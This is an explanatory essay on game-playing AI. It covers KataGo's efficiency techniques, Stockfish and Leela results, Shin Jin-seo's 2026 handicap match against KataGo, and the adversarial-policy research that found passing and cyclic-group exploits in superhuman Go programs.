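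Marcus's best evidence was a comparison with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no rules, game-specific representations or tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed, and inferred that AlphaGo's strength came partly from its extra built-in structure. He was guessing about the failure, but the AlphaGo Zero paper supports his inference. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, when it played the move its network ranked highest, its rating fell to 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

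One reply is that these parts are not knowledge of Go. Silver and colleagues used "tabula rasa" to mean without domain-specific human knowledge or data, and cited the same algorithm's success in several games as evidence. Convolution suits Go unusually well, since a pattern of stones usually means the same thing anywhere on the board and liberties depend only on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move, yet AlphaZero used the same network design for chess and won.

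Both sides are largely right, because they mean different things by "knowledge". DeepMind showed that a program can master Go without human strategy, but not that it can do so without suitable structure.

MuZero, which came out the year after Marcus's paper, was a partial test of his argument. He had expected that a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system. MuZero used the tree search and convolution of the board-game programs but, like the Atari system, chose its moves without rules. This counts against his expectation about the rules but supports his point about tree search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a method that did not plan, it learned the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower score.

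### KataGo and the cost of doing without knowledge

Few people could afford to repeat DeepMind's work. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero for Go, used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reported that KataGo became stronger than ELF after 19 days on at most 28 processors of the same type, or about 1.4 processor-years, which is roughly a fiftieth of what ELF used. KataGo won 60% to 64% of its games against ELF in three 400-game matches with different time settings.

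KataGo also began with random moves and learned without human games. Wu's improvements let it learn more from each game. Four of them would work in many domains, and two other sets of changes used knowledge of Go.

**Varying the amount of search.** Each game gives the value head only one result to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy head learns by copying the search, so it benefits from deep searches, which slow the games down. KataGo did a full search of 600 visits on a random quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the others, and trained only on the turns with a full search. This averaged 225 visits per turn, so the program could play about 2.7 times as many games as with full searches throughout. Wu later raised the two limits to 1,000 and 200.

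**Extra visits for unlikely moves.** The random noise in AlphaZero's training makes the search try unlikely moves, but a good move can look bad after one visit, and the search may then drop it. KataGo guarantees each move it has tried from the search's starting position at least √(2*PN*) visits, where *P* is the policy's probability for the move after noise is added and *N* is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 1% is guaranteed about 3.5 visits out of 600. Most such moves are bad, so KataGo subtracts the extra visits before training the policy, unless the search's results justified them.

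Convolution combines information from neighbouring points, so information from the far side of the board must pass through many layers to reach a given point. At a few places in the network, KataGo calculates averages and maximums over the entire board and feeds them back to every point. This helps in Go partly because of the ko rule, which stops players from endlessly recapturing the same stone. A player who wants to retake it must first play elsewhere, so a fight in one corner can depend on threats in another. Wu expected the method to help in other games too, since strong players prefer simple positions when they are ahead and complicated ones when they are behind.

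KataGo's policy head also predicts the opponent's next move. The program never uses this prediction in play, but training the policy head to make it improves the rest of the network with almost no extra computation.

**Predicting ownership and score** is the larger of the two Go-specific changes. AlphaZero's value network learns to predict only who wins. KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point at the end of the game. If it loses because it misjudged a group in one corner as alive, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction is wrong in that corner, and training can correct it there.

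Hand-written code works out several facts about the position and gives them to KataGo's network as input. These include which stones have one, two or three liberties, which areas are completely safe and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder. Wu also added two small rules that shorten the end of the game.

### The ladder problem

A ladder begins when a player threatens to capture a group that has one liberty left. The defender extends the group to gain a second liberty, and the attacker fills one of the two, so the group is again one move from capture. This can continue in a zigzag across the whole board. The attacker captures the group if it reaches the edge, but if it first meets a friendly stone, it usually escapes and leaves the attacker's stones badly scattered.

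Beginners learn ladders early because every move is forced. AlphaGo Zero learned them only after it had mastered much subtler ideas. According to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025), ELF OpenGo often mishandled them even though it was superhuman. Ladders are probably hard for these systems because the result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. A network that has mostly learned local patterns can't easily predict the result, and the search may not look far enough ahead to find it.

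KataGo avoids most of this difficulty because hand-written code identifies for its network which stones a ladder can capture and which moves would start one. This works only because people already knew about ladders. Removing human knowledge had made the Go programs stronger on average, but it had also left a weakness that a little of that knowledge could fix. Wang and colleagues, who later attacked KataGo, noted that its modifications protected it from some of the known weaknesses of earlier programs.

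Wu also varied KataGo's training in ways that had little to do with efficiency. The program trained on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19 and under several versions of the rules. About 5% of games began with extra moves for Black and another 5% with very unusual openings. Wu wanted KataGo to cope with poor moves by both sides so that amateurs could use it to study their own games. Marcus had noted that a person can switch to a board of another size, while AlphaZero would need retraining. KataGo learned to switch between sizes with a single network.

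### What each part of KataGo contributed

Wu measured the contributions with ablation tests, training runs that each left out only one technique. Each run lasted about two days, long enough to reach roughly the strength of a human professional. The last column of the table shows how many times as long the full version would have taken to train if it had learned as slowly as the run without that technique.

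| Technique left out | Type | Elo points lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search | general | 87 | × 1.37 |
| Fair trial for unusual moves | general | 53 | × 1.25 |
| Seeing the whole board | general | 176 | × 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 74 | × 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | × 1.65 |
| Hand-made features and endgame rules | Go-specific | 161 | × 1.55 |

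Multiplying the factors in each group gives a saving of about 3.6 times for the general techniques and 2.6 times for the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 times in all. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count equally, the general techniques account for about 57% of the measured saving and the Go-specific ones for 43%. This assumes that the techniques work independently. Wu never removed a whole group at once, so the true saving from either group could be larger or smaller.

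The division also depends on how one classifies the ownership prediction. The prediction is specific to Go, but Wu drew from it the general principle that when a result is made up of parts, training a network to predict the parts should help. A program that manages a warehouse, for example, could predict the delay at each loading bay as well as the total. If ownership prediction counts as a general technique, Go knowledge in the narrow sense saved a factor of only 1.55.

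The measured 9.1 is far below the overall 50. Wu suspected that 9.1 was too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The rest of the difference probably came from better engineering and from choices he did not test separately, such as starting with a small, fast network and moving to larger ones during training.

A factor of 2.6 is useful, but it doesn't settle which strategy to choose. If the compute available doubles every year, a program without the Go-specific techniques would reach the same strength about 16 months later. According to the bitter lesson, this advantage should shrink as compute grows, but the ablations are too short to show whether it does. Predicting ownership still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the network already judged positions well, but developers later trained KataGo for over 15,000 processor-days,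 about 30 times as many as in the original run.

### Games and the outside world

These experiments show that programs can become strong at Go without human strategy, and that some Go knowledge reduces the compute they need. This holds only where a program can easily practise on millions of games. KataGo, the most efficient of the programs, played 4.2 million training games. A laboratory running one physical experiment an hour would need 479 years to complete as many trials.

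MuZero reduces this problem less than one might expect of a system that was not given the rules. It could plan without a simulator but still needed one for training, when software applied the rules to every real move and reported the result. For each Atari game it used 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of continuous play. A more data-efficient version used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

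Planning also helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate learned model. MuZero kept improving in Go as it searched longer, but in Atari it improved only slightly and stopped improving at around 100 steps of search. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before scoring any points, MuZero averaged 0 points, compared with 4,753 for the human tester, even though it had a perfect simulator to practise in.

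Hidden information is another obstacle. MuZero's developers noted that their method does not directly handle games such as poker, in which players cannot see each other's cards. Marcus also cited the board game Diplomacy, in which players must form alliances and judge what others intend. He argued that success at Go, chess and shogi supports using the same methods on similar games, but that this support weakens as tasks become less similar.

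## Results of matches: chess engines, and people against KataGo

Chess is a good test of whether a more general method stays ahead of specialised ones. Specialised chess programs were already far stronger than any person when DeepMind applied AlphaZero to the game, and their developers kept improving them afterwards.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008. In 2017 Stockfish still judged positions entirely by a handwritten formula, which gave points for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many other features. It used this formula inside an alpha-beta search, which abandons a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. It also used hand-tuned rules to choose which moves to examine less deeply.

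In their 2017 preprint, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Chess programmers, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending more time on difficult moves. It had little memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and no library of openings. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish.

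Most of these objections do not apply to the matches in the 2018 paper. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had much more memory than in the earlier match. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with an opening library, and it still won with a tenth of its opponent's time. The hardware remained a problem, because AlphaZero ran on Google's own chips and there is no agreed way to compare those with ordinary processors. DeepMind never released the program, so nobody else could test it against later versions of Stockfish.

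### How Stockfish acquired a neural network

Volunteers continued AlphaZero's approach in Leela Chess Zero, which they started in January 2018. Leela uses a large network and runs on graphics processors.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small network of a type called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs two years earlier. It replaced much of the hand-written formula for judging positions but left the search in place. The network had to be small because an alpha-beta search judges millions of positions per second, and a network like Leela's is far too slow for that on an ordinary processor.

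NNUE gets its speed from the fact that a move changes very little of the board. In the original design, each input to the network is a yes-or-no fact such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f5". With 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for that piece, there are 40,960 such facts, and at most 30 are true at once. Each fact has its own list of 256 learned numbers, and the network's first layer adds up the lists of all the true facts. When a knight moves, one fact becomes false and another becomes true, so the program can update the old total instead of starting again:

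*h*(new) = *h*(old) − *w*(fact that became false) + *w*(fact that became true)

That takes two list operations instead of up to 30. Only a king's move forces a full recalculation, and only for that king's side. The remaining layers are tiny.

Stockfish's developers reported that the first release with NNUE would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the release before it. They trained the early networks on positions that Stockfish itself had scored. Later they relied heavily on data from Leela's self-play, and in 2024 they released a version with no hand-written evaluation left. The two programs now divide the work like this:

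| Part | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Judging positions | learned, small network | learned, large network |
| Choosing which moves to examine | mostly engineered rules | learned by the network |
| Search | alpha-beta with many hand-tuned shortcuts | Monte Carlo tree search |
| Training data | largely from Leela | its own self-play |
| Hardware | ordinary processors | graphics processors |

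Even the engineered parts of a chess engine depend a good deal on compute. When someone proposes a change to Stockfish's search, volunteers' computers play thousands of games with and without it, and the developers keep the change only if it helps.

### Stockfish and Leela in the championship

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is the best-known contest between chess programs. Each season ends in a 100-game final, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. These are some of the finals between Stockfish and Leela:

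| Season | Year | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 2019 | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 | 2020 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 (Stockfish's first with NNUE) | 2020 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 25 | 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Leela won twice against Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, but Stockfish regained the title just before it began using a neural network, so NNUE cannot fully explain its recovery. Stockfish has not lost a final since. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Leela did not reach the final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the score as 59–41 against Reckless, a newer program that also combines alpha-beta search with a small network. Leela is still close behind Stockfish, and lost to it by only 12.5 to 11.5 in the final of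 a shorter TCEC event in November 2026.

This history gives some support to the bitter lesson, because learning replaced decades of hand-written chess judgement, even in the program that had relied on that judgement most. But the more general method did not keep its lead. Stockfish's developers compressed the knowledge gained from self-play into a form that suited their search, which they kept specialised. Leela's volunteers have had far less compute for training than a large laboratory could provide, so the comparison does not show what AlphaZero's method could achieve with an AI company's budget.

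The scores also depend on how the organisers set up the games. Programs this strong would draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so the organisers choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, and each program plays both sides. According to the African Chess Confederation, the advantage is sometimes so large that whichever program has it wins. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that 47% of that season's final games were draws and that the programs had almost no freedom to choose an opening. Such a final measures how well a program turns an advantage into a win and defends a bad position. This format can favour one program. In Season 19, the scores were level as late as game 51, and Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced.

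A match also tests parts of a program that have little to do with either strategy. My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Leela lost a drawn position on time, probably because of a bug. Short matches are even less informative. After the 2026 final, a forum user pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the qualifying division. Blass (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, replied that the division had too few games for the score to count.

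### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Human players can no longer compete with the best Go programs on equal terms, so a match needs a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones. He lost the first and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

Lantz, in *Go Lives*, describes the two-stone handicap as roughly one extra move, because Black normally moves first anyway. In an even game in Korea, White also receives 6.5 points for moving second, but handicap games usually leave this out. If moving first is worth 6.5 points, an extra move is worth about twice that, or 13. Adding the 6.5 points White doesn't receive makes the handicap worth about 19.5 points, close to the 18.5-point lead that The Korea Times reported for the start of the third game.

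The same analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before he had made a move. Programs that produce such estimates learn from games between equals, so the figure describes how often a player of the program's own strength would win from that position, and it was a poor forecast for a person facing KataGo. Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* reports that in the first game the estimate began to collapse after 70 moves and KataGo was ahead by move 102. Shin later resigned.

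Shin had planned to avoid fighting. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* reports that before the match he put his chances at under 10% if a game became a fight and at 60–70% if he could reach the endgame. In the second game he steered into a standard sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. Later he did start a fight, by cutting a large white group in two. The cut increased his lead from 6 points to 8, but it made the position harder to play, so his estimated chance of winning fell, at one point to 89%. The third game was calmer. The commentator Park Jung-sang, quoted in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, was impressed that Shin had knowingly accepted a small loss in one corner to keep the game simple.

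### KataGo's hardware and settings

The Korean Go service Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model from 2020. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds per move. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo could evaluate 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. If these are visits, that is about 400 times the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues treated as superhuman, so too little search is unlikely to explain KataGo's defeats.

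Press coverage of the match named the graphics cards but not the network or the search settings, both of which can affect the result. KataGo's networks have become much stronger over the years, and it has a setting for handicap games that models the opponent as searching less deeply, which leads to more aggressive play. Shin remarked that KataGo did not take desperate risks even when it was behind. That is normal for a program that chooses its moves on the basis that the opponent will find the best reply, but it is a disadvantage for a player who starts 18 points behind and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Without the settings, nobody can tell how well Tygem had prepared KataGo for this task.

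### Why the result surprised people

Many experts had said one win for Shin would be a success, and The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought even six stones might be necessary. Other professionals had lost practice games to KataGo with three stones, and some with four. Shin's own account, reported in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, was a better guide to his chances. Before the organisers approached him, he had never lost with three stones and never won with two, but he began to win with two once he prepared seriously. So the gap between him and KataGo was already between two and three stones, and the match suggests it is now nearer to two.

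In *Code Name*, forum user pajaro (2026) recalls that the great player Go Seigen thought a game against God, a perfect player, would be uncertain with a handicap of two stones and a fairly sure win with three. If that is roughly right for Shin, KataGo may be close to perfect in ordinary play. But this is only a guess, and professionals' losses with three or four stones suggest that it was too optimistic for most players.

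Professionals have also learned from the programs. Park thought that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for such learning in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to estimate how strongly the fates of different groups and areas depended on one another at each move. Professionals since 2016 have kept more of the board unsettled than earlier players did, and in this respect their games look more like those of strong programs. However, this change began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and more complicated play is not necessarily stronger; Shin planned to keep things simple against KataGo.

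Luck could also explain much of the result. If Shin had only a 30% chance of winning each game, he would still win at least two games out of three about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). A standard 95% confidence interval for his chance per game runs from 9% to 99%. Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he did not think his wins compared with Lee Sedol's single win on even terms. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, he added that defensive play would not easily win an even game, in which he would have to fight and create complications.

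### Strength and exploitability

Shin won by protecting a head start with good, ordinary moves, rather than by leading KataGo into a type of position it misjudges, as the researchers who attacked its blind spots did. Even a perfect player would lose to a strong opponent who had enough handicap stones, so this kind of defeat is not a failure of robustness.

The match is slightly better evidence of KataGo's worst case than Lee's was of AlphaGo's, because Shin had spent months practising against programs of similar strength. But he was looking for a way to win three games in public with moves he understood. A computer search for weaknesses can play millions of games and try strategies that no professional would consider.

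Ratings have the same limitation, because they summarise results only against the opponents a program has played. As de Groot points out in *Article*, KataGo's published ratings compare its networks only with one another, so they cannot be compared with human ratings. Networks that learned from the same self-play games may also share a weakness, which games between them would rarely expose.

The Elo scale also cannot represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it predicts results only from the difference between two ratings. Go now has such a circle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the programs that researchers trained to attack KataGo, and those programs beat KataGo.

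## Experiments that attacked superhuman Go programs

Rock-paper-scissors has a similar circle, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Games with such circles are called non-transitive. Researchers had reason to think that strong Go programs would be largely free of these circles, mainly because of self-play.

### Why people expected self-play to give robustness

Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors would average −0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

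The exploitability of a strategy *s* is the largest value of *u*(*b*, *s*) − *v* over all possible opponents *b*, where *u*(*b*, *s*) is the opponent's average score against *s* and *v* is what the opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, *v* is 0, and a player who picks each option with probability 1/3 has an exploitability of 0. When neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

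A program's exploitability can be much higher than its losses in matches. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A nearly unexploitable program won 0.72 units a game from a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, only about 30% of what the best response would have won. An equilibrium strategy protects the player who uses it but is not designed to exploit the opponent's mistakes. For example, an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

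In one idealised form of self-play, each new version learns the best response to the average of all earlier versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average provably approaches an equilibrium. Real programs, however, train mostly against recent copies of themselves, only approximate the best response, and encounter only a tiny fraction of all positions. If each version of a rock-paper-scissors program learned only to beat the latest one, the program would go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version would beat the one before it but lose every game to the right reply. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on computing equilibria, reports that earlier methods usually cycled like this or failed to settle.

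There were still reasons to be optimistic about Go. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill increases, so that circles are common among beginners and rare among experts. Self-play should also expose the easy exploits and train the program to avoid them.

Strict exploitability is not very informative in games like Go and chess, in which nothing is hidden. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the right opponent beats both every time. They suggested also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning strategy. Wang and colleagues did so, and also wanted an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players whom KataGo beats, because otherwise they might simply have trained a better Go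 player.

### How the adversary learned

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second program only to beat it. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access. The adversary learned through a version of KataGo's own training procedure, with these changes:

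- It played against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from the positions in which it was its own turn to move. Learning from the victim's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
- Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching program would. The adversary's search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy network. This is an accurate model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates KataGo with search.
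- The adversary's network was small, and needed about a fiftieth of the calculation of KataGo's for each position. It started from random numbers, which encouraged it to try unusual strategies.

The researchers also tried a more accurate search, which ran KataGo's full search whenever it needed a reply. This helped in some positions, but it multiplied the computation required for the adversary's search by KataGo's number of visits.

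A program that plays at random loses every game against KataGo, so it gets little information about what works. The researchers therefore trained their adversary first against early versions of KataGo, which its developers had published. They switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won more than half of its games. In the longer of their two main training runs, they then raised the final version's search in steps from 1 visit to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before most of these steps.

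### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Training the adversary took 20.4 processor-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the adversary won. The adversary takes one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the standard rules for computer Go, software counts the board as it stands, and an empty area that touches stones of both colours belongs to neither player. The adversary therefore gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the empty areas around the scattered stones.

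Many Go players objected to this result. When a game ends, people agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. KataGo would have won easily under that custom. One reply in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* (2022) called the result valid but specific to strict computer rules.

Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained on versions of these rules, and that its network receives the rules as part of its input. They had also switched off the settings that make KataGo pass more readily to suit human opponents. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, and on average predicted a win by 134.5 points. It lost 247 of those games. KataGo had therefore misjudged the result under the rules it was using. This was a real failure, but it was one of judging when to stop, and it reveals little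 about KataGo's understanding of fights between groups.

The attack also worked only when KataGo used very little search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, 2022), an early account of the project, reported a win rate of over 80% against KataGo with nearly superhuman search. When the team later repeated its tests with settings closer to those of normal matches, the adversary won only 15% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits and could not exploit it at all with 32 or more.

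An older version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training, was far more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Without search, it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed as soon as passing would win. With a search of only four visits per move, it was much harder to beat this way.

The team patched KataGo by forbidding it to pass while it still had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a weakness in positions called seki, where opposing groups stand next to each other and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. The patched program could not pass, so it had to make the losing move. In one example, this turned an 8.5-point win into a 25.5-point loss. Another adversary learned to set up such positions consistently, although it lost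 to the unpatched KataGo.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, and the new adversary found a completely different strategy. It also worked against KataGo without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these games:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
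| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%. Even the lower end is notable, because 4,096 visits is 64 times the level that Tseng and colleagues treated as superhuman. At 10 million visits, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

This adversary took much more compute to train than the first. It used 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of the compute used for KataGo. About half of that would have been enough for most purposes, since an earlier version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits.

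More search made KataGo harder to beat. A Go expert on the team found the last winnable position in each of ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. But the adversary adapted as it trained against deeper search. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used 1,600 visits and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million, so it had to search further ahead to detect the threat. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

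### How a cyclic capture works

The expert described one typical game in detail. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary played White.

1. White opened so badly that KataGo put its own chances above 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, White began building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By ordinary standards this group was dead. Elsewhere White played near the edges and left the centre to Black.
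3. Black's stones surrounded the small group. In doing so they joined up into a ring, with the white stones inside it.
4. From move 74, White slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. This took more than 100 moves. Black answered few of them directly, probably because the network rated Black as very strong in that area.
5. The ring now had white stones on both sides, so it could be captured like any other group that runs out of liberties. Black could still have saved it with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find.
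6. Black played elsewhere. At move 189 White closed the last way out, and the ring was lost.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of such a game. It often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is far too late to save the ring.

The adversary gives up most of the board to make this possible, so it tends to win or lose by large margins. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists eight wins for the adversary against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, seven of them by more than 100 points, and two defeats, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

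The adversary developed this strategy over the course of training. After 220 million training steps, it was attacking large groups of many shapes and leaving many single stones around them open to capture. This beat KataGo without search, but almost never beat KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became its main method at around 270 million steps, but it did not learn to set traps deep enough to beat a searching opponent regularly until nearly 500 million.

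### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. To judge whether a group is safe, a network has to add up liberties and eyes that may be far apart. Wu suspects that it learns something like this rule: start anywhere in the group, follow its stones in every direction, and count liberties and eyes until the group ends.

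The network counts liberties correctly for a group with branches but no loop, because each walk along the stones reaches an end. On a large ring the walk never ends, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has 8 liberties and the groups around it have 12, so the ring will lose a race to capture. If the network in effect goes round the ring three times, it counts 24 liberties and rates the ring as much safer than its neighbours.

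A convolutional network could easily learn such a rule, because each layer only passes information between nearby points. To avoid counting liberties twice, the network would also have to track which ones it had already included, which is harder to learn. Small loops aren't a problem, because a few layers can process the whole shape at once.

Self-play did little to teach the network the harder rule. Wu estimates that the simple rule works in more than 99.9% of positions in natural games. Even when the simple rule is wrong in principle, the ring is often safe because it has enough liberties or eyes. The mistake therefore had almost no effect on KataGo's average results, which are what training improves.

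Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself matters. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The change had little or no effect on the score and did not alter the safety of the groups or the best move, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) in layer 26, with nothing comparable in earlier layers. This supports Wu's account of where the error arises, but it does not show that the network counts liberties more than once.

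The weakness was already partly known. A couple of years earlier, Wu had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, and found that both had a lot of trouble with rings. He regarded this as one of several known blind spots, like ladders. But nobody seems to have known that an opponent could produce such rings in almost every game. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after their adversary had found it.

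### Other programs and human players

To test whether their adversary's strategy worked in general or only exploited KataGo's particular habits, Wang and colleagues tried it, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so the predictions were often wrong.

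People were better at carrying the attack over to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. The project's page *Human games* lists his results. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096. On the online server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available, which ran a customised KataGo. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because he was too far behind. He also beat the same program after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a top professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

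Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. This suggests that the computer adversary's low win rates came mostly from its own limitations. It had learned exact sequences that worked against KataGo, while Pelrine understood the idea and could adjust when a program replied differently. KataGo therefore shares the blind spot with other programs that have similar networks and training.

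The cyclic adversary is itself a poor Go player. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games the adversary incorrectly modelled its human opponents as KataGo, but the team doubted that a better model would have changed much. These results complete the circle that the researchers were looking for, in which amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. They contradict the expectation that play at KataGo's level would be mostly transitive.

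### Attacks by other researchers

Timbers and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, had independently developed a similar method and used it on their own copy of AlphaZero. In the 2020 version of their paper, the method learned to beat AlphaZero however much search AlphaZero used, although more search made the exploit slower to find. But these wins, too, depended on how computers score a finished game, since human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of the paper reports win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 visits. They estimate that this opponent's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

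In chess, the same method beat a copy of AlphaZero from early in its training but failed against later ones. Timbers and colleagues thought it failed because their exploiting program started with random play, never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with weak opponents. The failure is therefore poor evidence that chess programs are robust, especially as the one tested could not beat Stockfish above its fifth strength level.

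Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, attacked single positions instead of whole games. They took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory one side already owned. They used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits, to check that the winning chances had hardly changed and that the original best move was still good.

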